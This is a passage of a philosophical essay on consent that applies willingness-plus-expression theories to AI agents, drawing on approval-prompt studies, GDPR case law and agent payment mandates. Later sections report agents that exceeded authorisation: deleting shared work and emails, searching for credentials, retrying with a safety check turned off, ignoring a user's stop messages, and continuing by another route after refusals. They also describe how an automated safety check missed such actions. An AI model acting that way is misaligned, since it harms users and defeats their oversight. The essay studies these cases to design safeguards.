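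Wertheimer discusses how strict the conditions for validity should be, whereas Dougherty uses the same terms for a person's ability to ensure that she does or does not consent. A person can have this ability without using it. The 350 willing owners who never answered may all have been able to say yes. If so, an expression requirement prevents some loans they were willing to make but does not reduce their positive autonomy.

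The predictor is worse for the 665 willing owners it rejects, because they have already said yes and can't change its prediction. If Ben instead asks a clearer question, a willing owner can answer it. A rule that requires two signs from Ruth therefore leaves her with more control than one that requires a sign from her and a judgement from someone else.

The predictor also doesn't give unwilling owners any more control, because they can already stop a careful borrower by not saying yes. It does protect 255 owners who said yes without meaning it, but that protection depends on the predictor's accuracy rather than on anything the owners do, and the predictor doesn't affect whether they consented. Under the two-part theory, none of the 300 unwilling owners who said yes gave up their rights, including the 45 whose cars borrowers still take.

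Renzo's objection to relying on predictions is weaker here, because borrowers who require both checks never take a car based on a prediction alone. They still let the predictor override some owners' decisions to lend. This matters less than overriding a refusal, because owners have a right that others not take their cars but normally have no right that others borrow them.

### Tadros's argument from control

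Tadros uses the idea of control to argue against the uptake view, on which Ruth consents only if Ben recognises that she is consenting. As Dougherty reports, Tadros suggests that Ben may owe Ruth a duty not to take her car because it is valuable for her to control what he owes her. If that is why the duty exists, we should expect her to be able to remove it. But if consent requires uptake, she can try her best to release Ben and still fail. Renzo's examples are someone who is distracted when you offer to lend him your bike, and an email that gets caught in a spam filter.

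Dougherty notes that the argument works equally well without this explanation of the duty, as long as it is appropriate for Ruth to control what Ben owes her. He accepts that the uptake view reduces her positive autonomy, but it does not reduce her negative autonomy, because it also requires her to try to communicate, which nobody does by accident.

Tadros's own attempt view gives Ruth more control, because she can usually try to communicate even if Ben does not understand her. But her control is incomplete, because she cannot consent if she knows, as Renzo's parent does at the security camera, that she has no way to communicate with him. If control were all that mattered, the argument would therefore support the mental view and count against any theory that requires expression.

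Dougherty doubts that the loss of control matters much in practice, because he thinks people can usually make themselves understood with a little time and effort. Suppose that 2% of the willing owners' yeses in the example never reach the borrower. The uptake view then implies that another 133 owners have not consented, which raises the total without consent from 3,350 to 3,483. But a borrower who waits for a yes would leave these cars alone under any theory, since he has not heard one. The uptake view adds only that taking one of the cars anyway would wrong an owner who had done her best to permit it.

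This makes the drawback of the uptake view look small, but it is unclear how much a theory of consent should depend on how often such problems occur. Dougherty suspects that frequency matters but admits that he cannot justify this to someone who disagrees. One reason to doubt it is that totals don't show how the failures are distributed. If 350 owners each fail to say yes once, they can all do better next time. But if a person can never give a signal, then under a rule that requires one, no act she would have welcomed counts as consensual, and she can do nothing about it.

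## Requiring both as a standard for automated agents

Ben has lived with Ruth for years, which helps him tell whether her yes is sincere. Software that acts for her usually has less evidence to judge by. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with other software, such as sending emails, changing files or making payments. If Ruth gives an agent access to her accounts, it needs her permission for what it does there, so it is a consent-receiver. Whether or not software can owe her a duty, the people who build and run it can.

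### Whose consent the agent needs

Ben asks Ruth for a particular thing, and she says yes or no. The user of an agent more often names a result and lets the agent choose the steps. If Ruth tells an agent to get her to the airport by six, she has agreed to pay for a taxi but not for travel insurance, even if the agent can buy it from the same account.

Access to an account is a poor guide to what its owner has permitted. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed another 115. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. The agent stayed within the access he had given it but went beyond what he had asked for. In terms of the matching condition, his words and his willingness both covered only the one project.

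An agent's action may also affect other people's rights, which the user cannot waive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told a coding agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job might have belonged to a colleague, in which case the user's agreement, however sincere, would not have been the colleague's consent. The same problem arises if Ruth asks an agent to publish an email that a friend sent her in confidence. The agent can rarely ask the friend, so it should stop or tell Ruth that the decision is not hers alone.

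### A rule about evidence

An automated agent cannot directly check whether a user is willing, so it cannot fully apply a definition of consent that requires both willingness and its expression. It can instead follow a rule based on that definition, under which it takes no consequential action without the user's expressed permission. Even with permission, it stops if it has evidence that the user does not understand the action or does not want it.

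The second half of this rule is less demanding than the predictor in the example of the borrowed cars. A clear yes is enough unless something counts against it, in which case the agent asks Ruth and she can settle the matter herself.

People can accept this rule without accepting the two-part theory. A mental theorist will treat Ruth's yes as evidence of her willingness and the signs of a mistake as evidence against it. Bolinger already accepts that strong enough evidence of a mistake can cancel a yes.

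### Four thousand emails

Suppose Ruth has 11,000 emails and tells an agent, "clean up my inbox". She hopes it will sort them into folders. The agent finds 4,000 emails more than two years old that it could permanently delete. They include 200 from a builder she is in a dispute with, and she reopened several of those yesterday.

If the agent needs only an expression of consent, what it does depends largely on what it accepts as one. It might treat "clean up" as permission to delete and do so immediately. A stricter version of the rule makes it ask whether to permanently delete 4,000 emails more than two years old. Ruth reads the question on a crowded train, forgets about the builder and taps yes, and the agent deletes all the emails.

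An agent that relies only on prediction infers from Ruth's past behaviour what she would accept. Researchers are already working towards such agents. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studies how users make permission decisions, to inform systems that would make them automatically. If Ruth has deleted old newsletters for years, the agent may predict that she would not miss most of the 4,000 emails. It would then delete them even if she had never mentioned her inbox. It might also refuse to delete the builder's emails after she had read the list and insisted on it.

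Under the rule requiring both, the agent asks the same specific question and waits for a yes. It then notices that she reopened some of the builder's emails yesterday, which suggests she has forgotten they are on the list. It deletes the other 3,800 and asks about those 200. If she says the dispute is over and she wants them gone, it deletes them, since she has removed its only reason for doubt.

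An agent that accepts either sign acts on whichever it has. The table uses the stricter version of the expression rule, under which "clean up" is too vague to permit deletion. It also assumes the agent predicts that Ruth would miss the builder's emails but not the other 3,800.

| What Ruth does | Expression only | Prediction only | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing about her inbox | Does nothing | Deletes 3,800 | Does nothing | Deletes 3,800 |
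| Says "clean up my inbox" | Asks | Deletes 3,800 | Asks | Deletes 3,800 |
| Taps yes to deleting all 4,000 | Deletes 4,000 | Deletes 3,800 | Deletes 3,800 and asks about the rest | Deletes 4,000 |
| Confirms that the builder's emails should go too | Deletes them | Keeps them | Deletes them | Deletes them |

Requiring both does better than the strict expression rule only in the third row, and only because Ruth happened to reopen the emails. If she had not, the agent would have had no reason to stop and would have deleted all 4,000. Most of her protection comes from the first half of the rule, which makes the agent ask a specific question before it deletes anything.

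Anthropic reports a similar case from its own records, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a software project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by matching their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on his own computer. Anthropic now considers such a request too vague to permit an irreversible deletion. Its rules treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a remark such as "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction.

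### How well approval tracks willingness

The first half of the rule helps only if people read what they approve. Most figures on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August 2026.

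If nearly all requests are for routine steps, a careful user will approve nearly all of them, so a high acceptance rate does not show that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. This is more revealing, but the comparison is also inexact, because a plan gives the user more to disagree with, and rejecting one may only mean asking for a better version.

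Anthropic also hired a research vendor to run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which a separate model reviews what the agent is about to do, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

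We can use these figures to work out what would have happened if every command had needed approval from both the testers and the automated check. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so together they would have stopped 943 commands and let 110 through. If their errors had been independent, about 100 would have got through, so the errors overlapped only slightly more than they would by chance. The testers would still have added almost nothing to the check, but the check would have added a great deal to the testers, since it blocked 800 commands that they approved.

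The experiment has limits. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make the automated check the default. The figures cover only dangerous commands, so they do not show how many harmless ones the check would block. In an earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the check blocked 0.4%.

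Users' own accounts support this. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports from volunteers, who may be reluctant to admit that they approve requests without looking. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than a stable preference, so software should not treat it as evidence that the user wants the same thing in future.

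Developers are not typical users. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. It attempted 11 actions that were part of the task and 7 that nobody had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. One group decided on every action. For the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

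| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant decides every time | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Model refers some actions to the participant | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Participant sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The model in the second group correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to participants, who then approved nearly half of them. So noticing a problem is not enough if the agent then shows the user an ordinary prompt. The agent should probably say what the problem is, for example that the user never asked for a lounge pass, though Yan did not test this.

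Participants in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. Their higher approval rate is hard to interpret because they saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had set to "ask". All three groups reported feeling in control, although the third was the least protected.

People may want an action they didn't request, so someone who approves the lounge pass may simply like the idea. A better sign of a gap between approval and willingness comes from participants who had earlier answered "never" when asked about actions of the same kind. Those in the third group later received prompts for 56 such actions and approved 24. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or they may not have thought much about either answer. An agent that requires both willingness and its expression would have good reason to mention the earlier answer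 and ask again.

Approval prompts are sometimes part of the reason people lose files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what would happen. Some reports fall into both groups. An unclear prompt might, for example, show only the name of a script, and approving it would let the script do anything in its code.

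A two-part theorist should distinguish reflexive clicking from automatic approval. Someone who clicks yes without reading has expressed permission for an act that she has no attitude towards, so she is not willing in the required sense. But someone who turns off the prompts may have deliberately decided to let the agent do whatever the task requires. That can be real consent to a broad class of acts. It still covers only what she was willing to accept, and it may not be valid if she had no idea what the agent might do.

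### What data protection law asks for

Websites have faced the problem of meaningless agreement for much longer than agents have, mainly because of cookie banners. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is one of the most developed attempts to say what a person must do before an organisation can treat her as having agreed. Its standard applies to consent to the use of personal data, so it does not settle when an assistant may delete its user's emails.

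Article 4(11), quoted in the ICO's guidance for UK organisations, *What is valid consent?*, defines consent as an "unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes". The indication must be freely given, specific and informed, and the person must give it "by a statement or by a clear affirmative action". This definition requires expression, but whether it also requires willingness depends on how we read "indication". A cloud can indicate rain that never comes, and in that sense Ruth's click could indicate a wish she does not have. But we might also say that nothing can indicate her wishes unless she has them, in which case the definition is close to a two-part theory.

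In practice the organisation has to look at outward behaviour. Thomas Helbing's *Consent (Article 6(1)(a) GDPR)*, a lawyer's summary, explains that the organisation must be able to prove that a person consented, which calls for a record of the wording, the time and the steps the person took. Nobody can record a wish, and a click is weak evidence of one, so the law relies on strict conditions surrounding the click to make it likely that the person meant it.

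The leading case on inactivity is *Planet49*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2019. A company ran an online promotional lottery, and its entry page had a pre-ticked box for consenting to advertising cookies, which users had to untick if they objected. The court held that leaving the box ticked was not valid consent. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2019), the court reasoned that nobody could objectively tell whether a user who left the tick in place had agreed, because she might have ignored the message.

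The judgment's demand for "active" consent supports the two-part theory less than it might seem to. The court objected to the pre-ticked box as poor evidence of what the user wanted, and someone who thinks consent is purely a mental state can accept that objection.

The court also held that pressing the button to enter the lottery was not consent to cookies. Users pressed it deliberately, but they were agreeing to something else. The CJEU's *Storing cookies requires internet users’ active consent* (2019) explains that consent has to be specific, and that the company also had to say how long the cookies would operate and whether third parties could access them. Similarly, Ruth's request to clean up her inbox is deliberate but does not cover permanent deletion. By the same standard, an agent that asks to delete 4,000 emails ought to tell her that she cannot get them back.

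However, the court's worry about ignored messages also applies to people who click. A tester who approves a dangerous command after 50 other prompts has performed a clear affirmative action, but may have read no more than the user who left a box ticked. *Planet49* rules out pre-ticked boxes as a sign of agreement, but approval fatigue produces another unreliable sign, a click that looks the same as one made with real agreement.

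### What a signature proves

Payment companies have a practical reason to care about consent, because they need to know who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a technical standard for purchases made by agents, relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has approved. Only someone with the right secret key can produce the signature, and it stops matching if anyone changes the signed text.

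If the user is present, she sees the final basket and approves both the purchase and the payment. The payment mandate contains a hash, a short code calculated from the details of the checkout, so nobody can use her approval to pay for a different basket. If she is absent, she approves a set of constraints in advance and the agent acts within them. PayPal's examples are a budget, a product category and a time.

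Suppose Ruth signs a mandate for an automated agent to buy her running shoes for up to £100 by Friday. On Thursday she buys a pair in a shop and forgets about the agent, which then orders another pair for £90. The signature is genuine and the order meets every constraint, but she no longer wants the shoes. Her signature doesn't establish whether she still consents, because that depends on whether consent ends when she stops being willing or only when she does something to withdraw it.

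| Question | Does a valid signature answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did someone with Ruth's key approve these terms? | Yes |
| Has anyone changed the terms since? | Yes |
| Was it Ruth who used the key? | Only if nobody else could have used it |
| Did she understand the terms and agree freely? | No |
| Does she still want the purchase? | No |

AP2 is meant to let a user give an agent specific authority and to let a merchant know that a request reflects her "true intent". Mandates serve the first purpose well. They help with the second only by recording what she approved, and she may have approved something she did not intend. A more precise mandate leaves less room for an order that fits her words but not her wishes. However, she has to write more of it, and she may not foresee relevant events, such as walking past a shoe shop.

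UCP (2026), a related standard for online shopping, explains that systems also store mandates as evidence of the user's consent and may check them days or months later. This helps Ruth if a merchant charges her for something she never approved. It helps her less if she tapped "sign" as thoughtlessly as people approve other prompts, because the merchant then has strong evidence that she agreed, even though she didn't mean to. A dispute procedure that treats the signature as proof of consent would in effect adopt the expressive view.

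### The costs of checking

Each extra question takes time. Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on decisions when they decided about every action, and 120 seconds when a model referred only some actions to them. The difference is small, but the day had only 18 actions, and a coding agent may ask hundreds of questions in a session.

Frequent questions may also make the answers less reliable. If the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment reflects fatigue, then asking Ruth about 50 harmless steps makes her less likely to notice the dangerous one. A rule that required her to express consent to every step would then make each expression weaker evidence of her willingness. This is a good reason to limit the rule to consequential acts and let the agent read, search and sort without asking again.

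The second half of the rule has a different drawback: Ruth may know exactly what she wants and find it irritating or insulting if an agent keeps asking whether she is sure. The agent should therefore need a specific reason to stop and ask, such as a conflict with something she said earlier, rather than a vague prediction that people like her might regret the decision. Once she has answered, it should not raise the same doubt again. An agent that kept asking until she gave up would be applying a kind of pressure that the conditions for valid consent are meant to exclude.

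An agent could also get better at detecting a user's unwillingness by monitoring her more closely, for example by timing her clicks, reading all her correspondence and building up a picture of her habits. But she has rights over that information too, and would have to consent to the monitoring. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 58.9% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. It would be odd to invade someone's privacy to respect her wishes about a smaller matter. An agent can avoid this by using only the information its task already gives it. Ruth's agent was already working in her inbox and could see which emails she had reopened.

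Anthropic's automated check receives even less information. It gets the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results the agent gets from other software. Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent might otherwise persuade the check that the user had implicitly agreed. When Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages, the check blocked things that users had plainly asked for. This division is sensible because evidence about what the user permits should come from the user, not from the agent proposing the action.

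How much checking is worthwhile depends on how bad an unwanted act would be compared with a missed one, as it did for the borrowed cars. Whether the act can be undone matters a great deal here. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a prompt should say whether and how the user can undo the act. Yan proposes that an agent could announce a reversible act and start a short countdown during which the user can cancel it. The table applies these ideas to Ruth's inbox.

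| Act | Can Ruth undo it? | What the agent should have first |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting emails into folders | Yes | Her general request |
| Moving 4,000 emails to a bin that empties after 30 days | Yes, for 30 days | Her general request, followed by a clear notice and a chance to cancel |
| Permanently deleting 4,000 emails | No | A specific yes, and a second question if anything suggests a mistake |
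| Publishing a friend's confidential email | No | A specific yes from Ruth, and her friend's consent |

The agent's best choice is usually the second row, moving the emails to a bin. This achieves most of what deleting them would and makes a mistake much less serious, and it is easier than finding out exactly what Ruth wants.

A two-part theorist may object to the countdown because it treats silence as permission, and Ruth may not be looking at her phone. If she has agreed to the arrangement in advance and knows that the agent will go ahead unless she cancels, her agreement can count as the expression, much as in the household where the keys hang by the door for anyone who needs them. If the developer switches the countdown on without her agreement, it resembles the pre-ticked box in *Planet49*. The countdown may still be reasonable for small matters, but the justification is that mistakes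 do little harm, not that she consented.

An act can wrong someone even if it can be undone. If Ben takes Ruth's car without asking and brings it back undamaged, Ruth can still complain. Some acts are also impossible to reverse even though they change nothing. Once an agent has told someone the contents of a private message, nobody can make that person forget them.

### Agents that go beyond what they were told

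A consent rule protects Ruth only if the agent follows it. Anthropic keeps a log of cases in which its agents did more than their users had authorised. The agents deleted shared work after misreading an instruction, searched for credentials nobody had given them for the task, and retried an operation with a safety check turned off. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the agent was trying to solve the user's problem but took steps the user had not agreed to.

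The automated check was meant to catch such cases, but an early version missed 17% of them in a test on 52 real examples. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly counted the user as having consented. For instance, a user might have told the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic says that the check finds "approval-shaped evidence" without verifying that it covers the act. This is a failure of matching, because the user did express approval, but that approval did not extend to what the agent did.

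In other cases the agent loses the rule. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, she explains in a post reproduced by Willison (2026). Her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense its record of the conversation, and in doing so it dropped the instruction. The agent began deleting emails and kept going when she messaged it to stop, so she had to run to the computer. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

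Yue had not agreed to any deletions, had said so in advance, and objected as soon as they began, which is all that a theory of consent could require of her. All four theories imply that the agent had no permission. Neither a stricter definition of consent nor a better rule written into the same conversation would have helped.

A refusal can also fail to do what the user wanted. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees denied several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. He could not tell whether the new route respected his refusal. The agent was entitled to look for an alternative if he had objected only to a particular command, but not if he had objected to what the command would achieve. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say which they mean.

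The more promising remedies work without the agent's cooperation. An email service could refuse to permanently delete more than a few messages unless the user confirms it on a separate screen, and a shop could refuse an order without a valid mandate. A signature is more useful here than as evidence of what Ruth wants, because an agent that has lost or ignored her instructions still cannot produce one without her key. But these checks enforce only the requirement of expression. Checking willingness means noticing, for example, that she reopened the builder's emails yesterday. That takes judgement, and whichever program makes it will sometimes be wrong.
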